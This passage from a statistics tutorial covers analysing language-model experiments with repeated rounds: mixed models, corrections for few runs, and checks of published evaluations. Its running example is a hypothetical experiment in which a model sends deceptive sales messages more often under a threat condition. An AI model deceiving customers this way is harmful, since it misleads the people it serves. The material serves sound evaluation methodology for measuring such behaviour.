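The model has no term eᵢⱼ because the probability pᵢ already determines how much the yes-or-no outcomes vary within a run. Software that reports an intraclass correlation for such a model usually sets the within-run variance to π²/3, or 3.29, the variance of the logistic distribution. With σ² = 2, the correlation would be 2/(2 + 3.29) = 0.38. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, cautions that an intraclass correlation calculated on this log-odds scale is larger than that of the yes-or-no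 scores themselves. Using 0.38 to calculate the design effect would therefore overestimate it.

### Conditional and marginal effects

Deception rates of 10% and 35% correspond to an odds ratio of 4.8. This is a marginal odds ratio, because it compares averages over all runs. The coefficient β₁ in the logistic mixed model is instead a conditional effect, comparing two runs with the same uᵢ, one with the threat and one without.

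The two differ because the log-odds scale is curved. Zeger, Liang and Albert gave an approximate conversion in *Models for Longitudinal Data* (1988):

marginal coefficient ≈ conditional coefficient / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

Suppose the between-run variance on the log-odds scale is 2. The marginal coefficient is log(4.8) = 1.58, so the conditional coefficient is about 1.58 × √1.692 = 2.05, an odds ratio of 7.8. The next table shows the deception rates this assumption implies for different runs.

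| Run's own tendency | Rate in A | Rate in B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 1.4% | 9.8% | 7.8 |
| Average | 5.4% | 31% | 7.8 |
| One standard deviation above average | 19% | 65% | 7.8 |
| Average rate over all runs | about 10% | about 35% | 4.8 |

The threat multiplies the odds by 7.8 in every kind of run (the conditional effect), but the odds ratio calculated from the average (marginal) rates is only 4.8. Both figures are correct. A company needs the marginal rates to estimate how many deceptive messages its customers will receive, while a researcher studying how the threat changes a given sales conversation may prefer the conditional effect.

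Setting uᵢ to zero gives the rate in an average run, which is 5.4% in A, while the average rate across runs is 10%. To get the average rate from a logistic model, the analyst draws many values of uᵢ, converts each to a probability and averages the probabilities. In a linear model, the two rates are the same.

Two experiments with the same conditional odds ratio can have different marginal odds ratios only because runs varied more in one of them. With a conditional odds ratio of 7.8, the marginal odds ratio would also be 7.8 if runs did not differ, but about 3.2 if the between-run variance were 6.

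The difference is small when the random effect is small, as in *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), a test of scientific reasoning. Twelve language models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns, proposing examples to discover a hidden rule. Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced each game to one row of data and fitted a logistic mixed model to the 1,200 games, with a random intercept for each language model. They included a fixed effect for the share of tests in a game that the player expected to confirm its current hypothesis.

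The coefficient for this share was −4.15, which is an odds ratio of 0.016 for success when the share rises from none of the tests to all of them. For a rise of ten percentage points, the odds ratio is 0.66. The standard deviation between language models was 0.553, so the marginal coefficient would be only about 5% smaller. The coefficient combines differences between language models with differences between games played by the same language model. Entering each language model's average share and each game's difference from that average as separate columns would show whether the association has the same direction in both cases.

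### Prompts as random effects

Suppose the experimenter uses ten items for sale and runs each several times in both conditions. Some items invite more deception than others, and the threat may have a larger effect for some than for others. A model with both features is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁B + u_run + v_item + w_item × B

`deceptive ~ condition + (1 + condition | item) + (1 | run)`

The random intercept v_item is an item's general level of deception. The random slope w_item is how much the threat's effect for that item differs from its average effect over all items. The slope allows a claim about items in general, because its variance measures how much the effect would change with a new selection of items.

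If every item appears equally often in both conditions, differences in the items' general levels cancel from the comparison. Leaving out the item intercept puts that variation into the error terms and makes the standard error too large. If the item slope is left out, the threat's effect is treated as the same for every item, and the standard error is too small for a claim about items in general.

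Mandujano Reyes made the first mistake and reports it. He compared six language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions from 14 subjects. His first mixed model had a random intercept for the subject but none for the question, and the standard error of a difference between two language models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding the intercept for the question lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 of a paired test:

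`score ~ model + (1 | subject) + (1 | subject:question)`

The paired tests found three of the 15 differences significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the corrected mixed model found two of those three. The third had a p-value of 0.0034 in the mixed model, against a threshold of 0.0033, so the two methods do not meaningfully disagree.

This formula has no random slope for subject, so it assumes that each difference between two language models is the same in every subject. This assumption may do little harm, since Kotawala found that such differences were hardly correlated within most MMLU-Pro subjects. A claim about subjects in general would still need the slope.

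Omitting a slope can cause a much larger error. In the earlier example, run rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the threat's effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10. With 500 runs per condition spread over ten scenarios, the correct standard error for scenarios in general is √(2 × 25²/500 + 10²/10) = 3.5 points. Without the random slope, the model gives about 1.6.

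A run can have a random slope only if it contains more than one version of the condition. In the original sales experiment each run has a single condition, so a slope is impossible. If the experimenter introduces the threat at round 11, each run has rounds with and without it, and the formula becomes

`deceptive ~ threat + (1 + threat | run)`

When matched pairs have one run per item and condition, the run's random intercept also absorbs the variation in the threat's effect. The linear version, with random intercepts for item and run, gives the same standard error as the paired t-test, 9.9 points.

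### A fixed benchmark or questions in general

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends GLMMs as an addition to the usual tools for testing AI systems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, or performance on all similar questions the benchmark could have included. Treating questions as random effects suits generalised accuracy, and the same choice arises when deciding whether to treat scenarios as fixed or random.

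NIST's overview, *New Report*, compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond. Averaging scores over questions in the usual way gave the widest intervals for generalised accuracy. Repeating each question narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further while giving similar accuracy estimates. Intervals were wider for generalised accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, so a difference between two language models can be clear on the benchmark but unclear for similar questions in general.

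The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, and NIST claims it only for well-specified models. Keller and colleagues checked the approach on simulated data as well as on the real benchmarks, which supports it better than narrow intervals alone would. But those benchmarks contain far more questions than a small behaviour experiment has runs, so their results are weak evidence for how well a GLMM would work with five runs per condition.

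A GLMM also estimates variance components, the amounts of variation that come from each level of the data. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of language models scored about 83% on average. One has questions about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results varied more between questions in the table task than in the logic task, but less between repeated attempts at the same question. In a new test, extra questions would therefore help more in the table task and extra repeats would help more in the logic task, even though the average scores were the same.

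### Trends, covariates and partial pooling

Like a cluster-robust regression, a mixed model can include the round number and its product with the condition:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁B + β₂t + β₃Bt + u₀ + u₁t

`deceptive ~ condition * round + (1 + round | run)`

Here t is the round number, and β₃ is the difference between the two conditions' trends. The random slope u₁ gives each run its own trend. Without it, the test of β₃ would treat chance differences between runs' trends as noise from separate rounds.

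If a feature such as whether the buyer asks about a defect varies both between runs and between rounds of the same run, the analyst should include two predictors in the model, the run's average and each round's difference from that average. Otherwise, a single coefficient will combine the effect of being asked about a defect with the effects of whatever else distinguishes runs that contain many such questions.

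The model also estimates a value for each run or item that lies between its own result and the overall average, an approach called partial pooling. For a run of m rounds, the linear model multiplies the run's difference from its condition's average by mV/(mV + W). For the run with 14 deceptive messages out of 20, this fraction is 0.88, so its estimated underlying rate is 66% instead of 70%. For a run in B that ended after two deceptive messages, the fraction is only 0.42, giving 62% instead of 100%. Partial pooling is useful for comparing scenarios when some have only a few runs, because small samples otherwise tend to fill both ends of a ranking.

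### A simulation of social media with missing slopes

People tend to rate a claim as truer after seeing it repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested whether language models do the same when they play social-media users. In each run, a model saw five feeds of four posts, and one statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

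The experiment used 100 statements, ten sets of feeds for each and three repetitions of every set. Four language models, three of them at two temperatures, rated truth, importance, interest and sentiment in separate runs, giving 336,000 ratings in total. If repetition raised all four ratings, the cause might be general familiarity, so Bouleimen and colleagues looked for a larger increase in truth ratings than in the others.

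They fitted a linear mixed model with fixed effects for repetition, the kind of rating, the language model and all their combinations. Random intercepts covered the statement and the simulation, meaning the particular set of feeds:

`rating ~ repeated * attribute * model + (1 | statement/simulation)`

The slash in the random-effects term nests simulations within statements. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.98 points for Gemma-3-4b, 1.01 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B, with no clear change for GPT-5-nano. Because Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, the paper attributes its increase in truth ratings to familiarity, but it classifies Gemma's increase as a genuine illusory truth effect.

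Each statement appears both repeated and new, so the design allows a by-statement random slope for repetition, but the formula contains only random intercepts. It therefore assumes that repetition has the same effect on every statement for a given language model and kind of rating. Other results in the paper contradict this assumption. Gemma's truth ratings rose less for statements that already had high ratings, and did not rise for the ten statements of opinion.

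Bouleimen and colleagues also ran a simpler regression with one average per statement. For Gemma's truth ratings at temperature 1, it gives a standard error of about 0.11 for the effect on a neutral statement, compared with 0.028 for the average effect in the mixed model. The two effects are slightly different quantities, but that can't explain much of such a large gap. An increase of one point is clear with either standard error, but Llama's increase of 0.10 would not be clear with the larger one. A standard error four times larger would also cast doubt on the difference of 0.28 between Gemma's increases in truth and sentiment, which supports Gemma's classification. A paired t-test on the 100 statements, with one difference per statement, would be a simple check.

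In the mixed model, statements account for 24% of the variance left by the fixed effects, and simulations account for 25%. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that the surrounding feed influences ratings as strongly as the statement does. But the model has only one intercept per statement for all four kinds of rating, even though a statement can be both obviously false and very important. Such differences between a statement's ratings have to go into the other variance components, so the 25% may reflect more than the feeds.

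A preliminary model added a random intercept for the repetition number and estimated its standard deviation at 0.00008. The paper takes this as evidence that replies to identical prompts were effectively deterministic. But the formula groups together all conversations labelled repetition 1, although these are separate conversations with different language models and share only that number. The variance between repetition numbers would be close to zero even if every reply varied at random, because the random variation would go into the residual, whose standard deviation was 1.47. Comparing the three replies to each identical prompt would directly test whether they were deterministic.

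### How many random effects to include

Psychologists have argued for years over which random effects to include, because in many of their experiments every participant sees the same words or pictures. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013), Barr, Levy and colleagues recommend the maximal model, which includes every random intercept and slope that the design justifies. In their simulations, models with only random intercepts produced too many false positives when the condition varied within participants or items.

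In *Balancing Type I error and power in linear mixed models* (2017), Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues agree that omitting important slopes is dangerous but show that the maximal model can lose power when the slopes vary little. In their simulations, choosing the random effects with a statistical criterion, such as one that balances fit against complexity, gave more power without raising the false-positive rate.

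A small experiment on language models gives such a criterion very little to work with. Five items provide only five estimates of the threat's effect, so failing to detect variation in the slope is weak evidence that there is none. If the claim concerns items in general, it is safer to keep the slope for the main condition and simplify elsewhere, starting with the correlation between intercepts and slopes. In lme4, a double bar removes this correlation, provided that the condition is coded as a number:

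`deceptive ~ threat + (1 + threat || item) + (1 | run)`

Any model of rounds should keep the random intercept for the run. Before seeing the results, the analyst should also write down the order in which she will simplify the model, because each version can give a different p-value.

### A between-run variance of zero

With few runs, the software sometimes estimates the between-run variance at exactly zero because the runs happen to differ very little. lme4 then displays a message that the fit is singular. In models with random slopes, an estimated correlation of exactly 1 or −1 is another sign of a singular fit.

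If the true intraclass correlation is 0.05, runs have 20 rounds and the data are roughly normal, the estimated correlation is zero in about 14% of experiments with five runs per condition and 25% of those with three. The model then treats all rounds as independent, although the correct standard error is 1.4 times the one it reports. Mandujano Reyes encountered such a fit while simulating weakly clustered yes-or-no scores. Both variances were estimated as zero, which reduced the mixed model to an ordinary regression without warning.

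A singular fit is therefore not evidence that runs are alike. To compare conditions, the analyst can go back to a t-test on the run rates, which has 8 degrees of freedom whatever the estimated variance. She can also add a penalty that keeps the estimated variance above zero.

### All-or-nothing conditions

If all runs in A had been completely honest, the log-odds of deception in A would be minus infinity, so the estimated effect of the threat would be infinite. Statisticians call this separation. The software stops at a very large coefficient with an even larger standard error. A Wald test, which divides the coefficient by its standard error, then finds no significant effect, although the permutation test in an earlier section gave a p-value of 0.008 for the same counts.

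Separation occurs in the actual sales data if the outcome is whether a run contains any lie, because all five runs in B contain one. Firth's penalty, a common one, is equivalent in this simple comparison to adding half a run to each of the four counts. The odds ratio is then finite, at (5.5 × 2.5)/(0.5 × 3.5), or about 8, but the data contain too little information to estimate it precisely, and the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to more than 200.

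Single runs can also be deceptive in nearly every message or in none. A normal distribution of log-odds across runs describes such data poorly. The beta-binomial model draws each run's deception rate from a beta distribution, which can have peaks at 0% and 100%. With an average deception rate of 10% and an intraclass correlation of 0.27, the model predicts no deceptive messages in 53% of 20-round runs, compared with 12% if rounds were independent.

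### Over-confident tests

A Wald test with a normal distribution treats the between-run variance as known. In the linear model of the sales data, it gives a p-value of 0.08 instead of 0.12. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood instead of REML makes the standard error smaller and lowers the p-value further, to 0.051. A z-value is a warning sign, and so is a t-value whose degrees of freedom are close to the number of rounds, because a comparison of ten runs cannot have 198 degrees of freedom.

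Satterthwaite's method estimates the degrees of freedom from the uncertainty in the variances. The Kenward–Roger method does this too and enlarges the standard error to correct for small samples. Both give 8 degrees of freedom for the sales data. The usual R packages offer them only for linear mixed models.

For logistic models, the analyst can use a parametric bootstrap: fit the model without the threat, simulate many data sets from it, and count how often adding the threat improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real data. This avoids the normal approximation, but the simulations rely on the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance between runs, which tends to be too small when there are few runs.

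### Correlation that the intercept misses

A random intercept implies that any two rounds in a run are equally correlated, which is not true of the chain of messages from the first section. When all runs have the same length, this mismatch does not affect a comparison between conditions that stay fixed within runs, because the linear mixed model then gives the same result as the t-test on run rates.

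It does affect comparisons within runs. Suppose messages follow that chain and the experimenter compares the first ten rounds with the last ten. A model with only a random intercept gives a standard error about half the correct size, because it treats the remaining variation in neighbouring rounds as independent. Plotting the correlation between residuals against the number of rounds separating them can reveal the problem. If the correlation is clearly higher for neighbouring rounds than for distant ones, the intercept has not captured all the dependence.

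A random slope for the change at round 11 solves this problem because it makes the test depend on how much the before-and-after differences vary between runs. The analyst can also model the fading correlation directly. Adding the previous message as a predictor instead changes what the threat's coefficient measures. If the threat causes one lie and that lie causes the next, the coefficient will no longer include the threat's indirect effect on the second lie.

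### Priors and very small data sets

Bayesian analysis is another remedy for unstable fits. The analyst specifies a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before she sees the data, and combines it with the data to get a posterior distribution. For the effect of the threat on the log-odds, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 puts 95% of the probability on odds ratios between 1/19 and 19. This prior prevents infinite estimates while still allowing large effects.

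With ten runs, the prior can strongly influence the result. The next table shows the results of combining the estimated effect of 25 points (standard error 14.3) with each of three normal priors centred on zero. The calculations assume the standard error is known, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Posterior average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 23 points | −4 to 50 |
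| 20 points | 17 points | −6 to 39 |
| 10 points | 8 points | −8 to 24 |

An analyst who reports only the last row is mostly reporting her prior. A sensitivity check repeats the analysis with several reasonable priors, as here, and shows all the results. It should also vary the prior for the between-run variance, because that variance determines how much weight the rounds of one run get.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present the UK AI Security Institute's Bayesian framework for mixed-effects models. They claim it gives robust estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, adds in its summary that the framework can reduce the amount of data required, which is useful when a single task costs hundreds of dollars.

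The small-data example uses four language models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, with about ten repeats per task and language model. Most tasks were either always or never solved, and a beta-binomial model fitted better than a binomial one. But the ten repeats of one task were part of a data set of 11,650 observations, so partial pooling could use information from many other tasks, which isn't available with only ten sales runs in two conditions. The example also doesn't test how often the intervals contain the true value in small samples, so it illustrates the claim but doesn't establish it.

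Their priors would also need changing for an experiment with few runs. In another example, they compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on coding (47%) and reasoning (84%), using a prior that puts 95% of the probability on a standard deviation between domains below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The two domains differ by 1.8 on that scale. With 8,025 answers, the data easily outweigh the prior, but using the same prior for the between-run variance in the sales experiment would mean assuming that runs in the same condition are nearly identical.

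Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, which would expose this. The analyst simulates data from the prior alone and checks whether they look plausible. If the average rate is 35% and the rate barely varies between runs, about 97% of 20-message runs would contain between 3 and 11 deceptive messages, but condition B has runs with 1, 12 and 14.

They also argue that averaging data before a t-test removes variation and makes overconfident conclusions more likely. That criticism does not apply to runs of equal length with one condition each, because the mixed model and the t-test on run rates give the same answer.

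Their rule for comparing intervals is riskier. They treat two language models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies within the wider one. An interval from a few runs can be wide enough to contain almost any other. For example, an interval of 0% to 70% for condition B would make it "equivalent" to any condition with a precisely measured rate of 10%. The posterior distribution of the difference between the conditions avoids this problem because it stays wide when the data are weak.

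## Choosing the analysis and checking a published one

For the ten sales runs, a t-test on run rates, a corrected cluster-robust regression and a linear mixed model fitted by REML all give a p-value of about 0.12. The p-values can differ much more when run lengths vary, the behaviour is rare or the software omits a correction for few runs. Simulations can show which method is right because the true difference is known, which it isn't in a real data set. Medical statisticians have simulated many trials that assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment.

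### Simulated trials with yes-or-no outcomes

Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, simulated trials with 8, 12, 20 or 30 clusters, half in each condition. Clusters averaged 10, 50 or 1,000 people, and their sizes were equal, moderately varied or very varied. The outcome occurred in 10% or 30% of the control group, and the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. They generated 1,000 data sets for every combination of settings, with and without a true effect.

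They compared three kinds of analysis: a t-test on each cluster's log-odds, a GLMM with a random intercept for each cluster, and generalised estimating equations (GEE). GEE is a regression that uses cluster-robust standard errors and can also include an assumed pattern of correlation within clusters. The table shows the best version of each. All three use a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus two.

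| | t-test on cluster summaries | GLMM | GEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a false-positive rate above 6.4% | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Scenarios with a false-positive rate below 3.6% | 5% | 42% | 17% |
| Average power compared with the t-test | – | 2 points higher | 3 points lower |

With 1,000 data sets per scenario, a test with a true false-positive rate of 5% will show a rate above 6.4% in about 2.5% of scenarios by chance. The t-test and the GLMM did so in 1% of scenarios, which is no cause for concern. The share for GEE is less certain, because the paper gives 6% in one place and 3% in another. GEE's excess false positives came from trials with large clusters of very different sizes.

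The GLMM's low false-positive rates occurred mostly with small clusters. With eight clusters averaging 10 people each, it gave false positives in 0.8% of trials with no true difference. It still had the most power when cluster sizes varied a lot, averaging 10 percentage points more than the t-test, but had 2 points less when sizes were equal. GEE performed worst when clusters differed strongly. Its power was 10 points lower than the t-test's at an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and 8 points higher at 0.001.

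These results depend on details that are easy to leave out of a paper's methods section. The successful GLMM used restricted pseudo-likelihood, which applies the REML idea to yes-or-no data. Fitting the same model by maximum likelihood gave standard errors that were too small, and the false-positive rate averaged 7% with 8 or 12 very large clusters and an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The R function `glmmPQL` implements something close to the restricted method, but lme4 does not. Weighting the clusters in the t-test by their estimated precision also made it perform worse, especially with small clusters and a rare outcome.

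Thompson and colleagues recommend either the unweighted t-test or the restricted GLMM for trials with up to 30 clusters. They applied both to a trial with nine clusters per condition, which tested a pill box that reminds tuberculosis patients to take their medication. Both methods gave a p-value of 0.013, compared with 0.009 for the GLMM fitted by maximum likelihood.

### What happens without a correction

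Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, simulated a continuous outcome with no true effect, using 6 to 100 clusters of equal size. Clusters had either 5 people and an intraclass correlation of 0.15, or 100 people and a correlation of 0.01, with 50,000 data sets for each setting. With six clusters, the false-positive rate was about 8.5% for uncorrected mixed models and 18.5% for uncorrected GEE. The GEE rate matches the one calculated earlier for uncorrected cluster-robust errors with three runs per condition. With 70 clusters, the rates were still slightly too high, at up to 5.6% for mixed models and 6.0% for GEE. A small-sample correction or a test on cluster averages kept the rate below 5.2% in every setting.

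They also reanalysed the six-hospital transfusion trial. With every method they used, they found that patients under the stricter policy received 0.7 fewer units of blood on average.

| Analysis of the transfusion trial | p-value |
|---|---|
| Regression that ignores hospitals | below 0.001 |
| GEE, uncorrected | 0.01 |
| Mixed model, uncorrected | 0.01 |
| Mixed model, Satterthwaite's degrees of freedom | 0.04 |
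| t-test on hospital averages | 0.12 |
| GEE, corrected | 0.15 |

The analyses in the three lower rows are all defensible, yet one of them gives a p-value below 0.05. That value, 0.04, depends on the mixed model's assumptions about how hospitals vary, because a two-sided permutation test with three hospitals per condition cannot give a p-value below 0.10.

Kahan and colleagues reviewed 100 randomly chosen cluster trials published in 2011 to see how common the problem was. Of the 99 that stated their number of clusters, 64 were at risk of too many false positives. Fourteen of these reported no allowance for clustering, and the other 50 analysed individual patients in fewer than 40 clusters without reporting a correction. The findings of the trials at risk were not necessarily false, and some researchers may have used a correction without mentioning it. But none of the 67 trials that used mixed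 models or GEE reported one.

### How far trials resemble model runs

The median trial in the review had 25 clusters with a median size of 31 patients, which would be a fairly ordinary size for a language-model experiment. Ten sales runs are also within the range that Thompson and colleagues simulated, but the highest intraclass correlation they simulated was 0.1. Fitting their restricted GLMM to the sales data gives a between-run variance of about 2 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation of 0.37 by their definition. The t-test's advantage over GEE grew with the correlation, so the t-test would probably do well at 0.37 too, but they did not test this.

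A bigger gap is that Thompson and colleagues did not test rates below 10%, while a model may misbehave in one round out of a hundred. Even at 10%, the t-test on log-odds underestimated the effect when clusters averaged ten people, because many clusters had no events. Log-odds are undefined for such clusters, so the method adds half an event and half a non-event to each one. A clean run of 10 rounds then counts as a rate of 4.5%, and a clean run of 40 rounds as 1.2%. If the threat shortened conversations, it would appear to increase deception even among runs with no lies. Using each run's plain rate avoids this.

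In Thompson and colleagues' simulations, skewed distributions made no difference to the results, but the skew was only moderate. For very skewed data, they recommend the t-test on cluster summaries or GEE over a GLMM. Runs that are either entirely deceptive or entirely honest are an extreme case of skew.

Model experiments have some advantages over trials. Fresh runs of one prompt start out identical, whereas hospitals differ in staff, patients and equipment, and six of them can easily end up unevenly divided. An experimenter can also add runs after an ambiguous result, subject to a stopping rule, but a trial can seldom recruit more hospitals. The main disadvantage is that the condition can change a run's length, while the simulated trials drew cluster sizes at random.

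### A procedure for choosing

Lin's rule is to aggregate when the summary of each cluster is what the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and to use a model or clustered errors otherwise. For experiments with repeated rounds, this leads to the following steps:

1. If each run has one condition, runs have similar lengths and the question is about an average rate, reduce each run to one number and use Welch's t-test. Add a permutation test if the run rates are very skewed.
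2. If the question is about an average effect but requires covariates that change between rounds, or gives every round equal weight in runs of different lengths, use a regression with CR2 standard errors and the matching degrees of freedom.
3. If prompts are crossed with conditions, the condition changes within runs, or the question concerns trends or sources of variation, use a mixed-effects model. Include a random slope for any effect that the claim extends to new prompts or runs.
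4. If any condition has fewer than about five runs, use an exact test or only describe the runs, whatever the earlier steps suggest.

The simulations give some idea of what "similar lengths" means. The t-test lost only 2 points of power compared with the GLMM when the standard deviation of cluster sizes was half their mean, but 10 points when it was 0.8 times the mean. The loss was smaller at higher intraclass correlations.

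Simple versions of the designs in step 3 don't need a mixed model. If every scenario appears equally often in both conditions, a paired t-test on the scenario differences is enough. If the threat starts at round 11, the analysis can use one before-and-after difference per run. A mixed model is needed when a design combines such features, when the data are unbalanced, or when the experimenter wants to know how much variation comes from prompts and how much from runs.

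If two methods seem equally suitable, the simpler one has the advantage that readers can check it with a calculator.

### The sales data under each method

The next table collects the p-values for the effect of the threat, including two new ones for the methods that Thompson and colleagues recommend.

| Analysis | Reference distribution | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two-proportion z-test on rounds | Normal | 0.00002 |
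| Cluster-robust regression, uncorrected | Normal | 0.051 |
| Linear mixed model, maximum likelihood | Normal | 0.051 |
| Linear mixed model, REML | Normal | 0.08 |
| Student's t-test on run log-odds | t, 8 degrees of freedom | 0.08 |
| Cluster-robust regression, CR1 | t, 9 degrees of freedom | 0.10 |
| Logistic mixed model, restricted pseudo-likelihood | t, 8 degrees of freedom | 0.11 |
| Student's t-test on run rates | t, 8 degrees of freedom | 0.12 |
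| Cluster-robust regression, CR2 | t, 8 degrees of freedom | 0.12 |
| Linear mixed model, REML | t, 8 degrees of freedom | 0.12 |
| U-test on run rates | All 252 splits, by rank | 0.12 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 1,024 sign combinations | 0.12 |
| Welch's t-test on run rates | t, 6 degrees of freedom | 0.13 |
| Cluster-robust regression, CR3 | t, 9 degrees of freedom | 0.13 |
| Permutation test on run rates | All 252 splits | 0.15 |
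| Welch's t-test, cautious version | t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.16 |
| Fisher's test on runs with any lie | 45 arrangements | 0.44 |

The largest gap by far is between the z-test and the other methods in the table. The z-test is the only one that treats the 200 rounds as independent.

The next three rows use runs as units but do not fully account for there being only ten runs, and CR1 corrects only part of this error.

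The remaining differences come mostly from what each test compares. On the log-odds scale, the gap between 0 and 3 deceptive messages is five times the gap between 12 and 14. Using this scale reduces the influence of B's two most deceptive runs and makes the variances of the two conditions similar, so the p-value falls to 0.08. The estimated odds ratio is 5.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 40. The logistic mixed model also uses this scale but gives less weight to runs with few deceptive messages, whose log-odds are imprecise. Fisher's test gives a much higher p-value because it ignores how many deceptive messages each run contains.

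Apart from Fisher's test, the analyses that account for the small number of runs give p-values from 0.08 to 0.16, all similarly weak evidence. In another data set, the p-values could range from 0.03 to 0.07, and an analyst who tried every method could report whichever result she liked. She should name one method in advance and present any others as checks.

Ma, Thabane and colleagues (2009) recommend such checks in *Comparison of Bayesian and classical methods*, after applying nine methods to a Canadian trial of blood-pressure clinics. The trial had 28 family practices with 55 patients each. At the end, 57% of patients in the clinic group and 53% in the other group had their blood pressure under control. None of the nine methods found a significant difference, though a Bayesian mixed model gave the widest interval. Even the method that ignored the grouping of patients by practice found no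 significant difference, so this agreement is little evidence of how the methods would compare on a borderline result. In the transfusion trial, where the estimated effect was larger relative to its uncertainty, the choice of method mattered a great deal.

### Fewer than five runs

A simple rule is to treat results from fewer than five clusters as descriptive, which means showing every run, describing what happened and giving no p-value. Kahan and colleagues provide some support for this caution, noting that little research has examined small-sample corrections with fewer than ten clusters and that the corrections may fail in some of these cases.

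The rule is too strict if it means that no valid test exists. When the experimenter assigns runs to conditions at random, permutation tests and Fisher's test keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% with any number of runs, but they have little power when there are few runs. With two runs per condition, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/6, or 0.33, so testing is pointless. With four runs per condition, a permutation test can reach the 5% level only if every run in one condition has a higher rate than every run in the other.

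Suppose the threat really raises deception by 25 points, and run rates are normally distributed with the variance estimated from the sales data. An experiment with four runs per condition would have about a 17% chance of such a complete separation. A t-test would detect the effect about 26% of the time, but its false-positive rate is guaranteed only if the run rates are normal. Either way, failing to find a difference would be very weak evidence that the threat has no effect.

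If only one condition is expensive, extra runs in the other can lower the smallest p-value possible in an exact test. With three runs in B and 12 in A, there are 455 ways to divide the 15 runs between the conditions, so the p-value can be as low as 0.002. But the estimate of the average effect still depends on only three runs in B.

The five-run rule is therefore best used to limit claims about the size of an effect. Three deceptive runs out of three, compared with none out of 12, is good evidence that the threat has some effect, but it doesn't justify reporting that the threat makes the model deceptive 100% of the time.

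### Checking a published result

A reader can check most papers by looking for six things:

- the number of runs in each condition, since a total number of rounds or messages is no substitute
- a plot or table with one entry per run, which shows whether one or two runs produced the result
- the rate that the paper reports (pooled, run-averaged or any-occurrence) and the length of the runs
- the unit of the statistical test
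- the correction for few runs, including the type of standard error and the degrees of freedom
- the data, for which a file with one count per run is often enough.

Papers often don't state the unit of the test, but readers can sometimes infer it from the results. For example, degrees of freedom close to the number of rounds suggest that the test treated each round as an observation. When a chi-square test compares two groups, the statistic cannot exceed the total number of observations, so a value of 30 from an experiment with ten runs must come from counting units smaller than runs, such as rounds.

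If a paper gives only pooled counts, a reader can still calculate how much clustering it would take to overturn the result. Dividing a z-value by the square root of the design effect gives its approximate value after allowing for clustering. For runs of m rounds, the result stops being significant when the intraclass correlation exceeds

((z/t\*)² − 1) / (m − 1)

where t\* is the 5% threshold of a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of runs minus two. For the sales data, z is 4.2, t\* is 2.31 and m is 20, so the limit is about 0.12. The estimated correlation is 0.27. Had the limit been 0.8, a reader could have trusted the result without seeing the individual runs.

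### Checking an auction experiment

In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models bid in auctions as people do. Each auction had three bidders, played by GPT-4 models. Each bidder was told how much the prize was worth to it, a random amount from 0 to 99 dollars, and submitted a secret bid. The highest bidder won. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it profits only by bidding less than the prize is worth to it. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the best strategy is to bid exactly what the prize is worth to the bidder.

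The paper reports more than 1,000 auctions, but each of its four basic formats had only five experiments of 15 rounds. Each experiment counts as one run because, as the appendix shows, its rounds were far from independent. After each round, a bidder saw all the bids, wrote a reflection on what it could have done differently, and used that reflection and the history to plan its next bid. The three bidders could therefore influence each other, and a plan such as bidding 65% of the prize's value could persist for many rounds.

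The paper reports how often bidders bid below, at or above their value, and these percentages correspond to 225 bids per format (5 × 15 × 3). Bidders bid below their value 82% of the time in first-price auctions and 66% of the time in second-price auctions. These rates pool bids across experiments, but averaging the rates from each experiment would give the same figures because all experiments had the same length. The plots show individual bids without indicating which experiment they came from.

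Shah and colleagues compared the formats using chi-square tests. The table of results does not give the number of observations, but the statistics range from 11.8 to 59.5. Two formats have only ten experiments between them, so the statistic could not have exceeded 10 if each experiment counted as one observation. The tests must have used individual bids or auctions as units, which is pseudoreplication.

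The differences may still be real. A z-test on the share of bids below value in first-price and second-price auctions gives z = 4.0. With 45 bids per experiment, an intraclass correlation above about 0.045 would make that result non-significant. Redrawing values every round adds variation within experiments and lowers the correlation, while bidding plans that persist across rounds raise it. Shah and colleagues mention a wide range of such plans. They also said that code and data would be available, which would help because anyone with the bids could calculate one rate per experiment and compare the five first-price rates with the five second-price rates.

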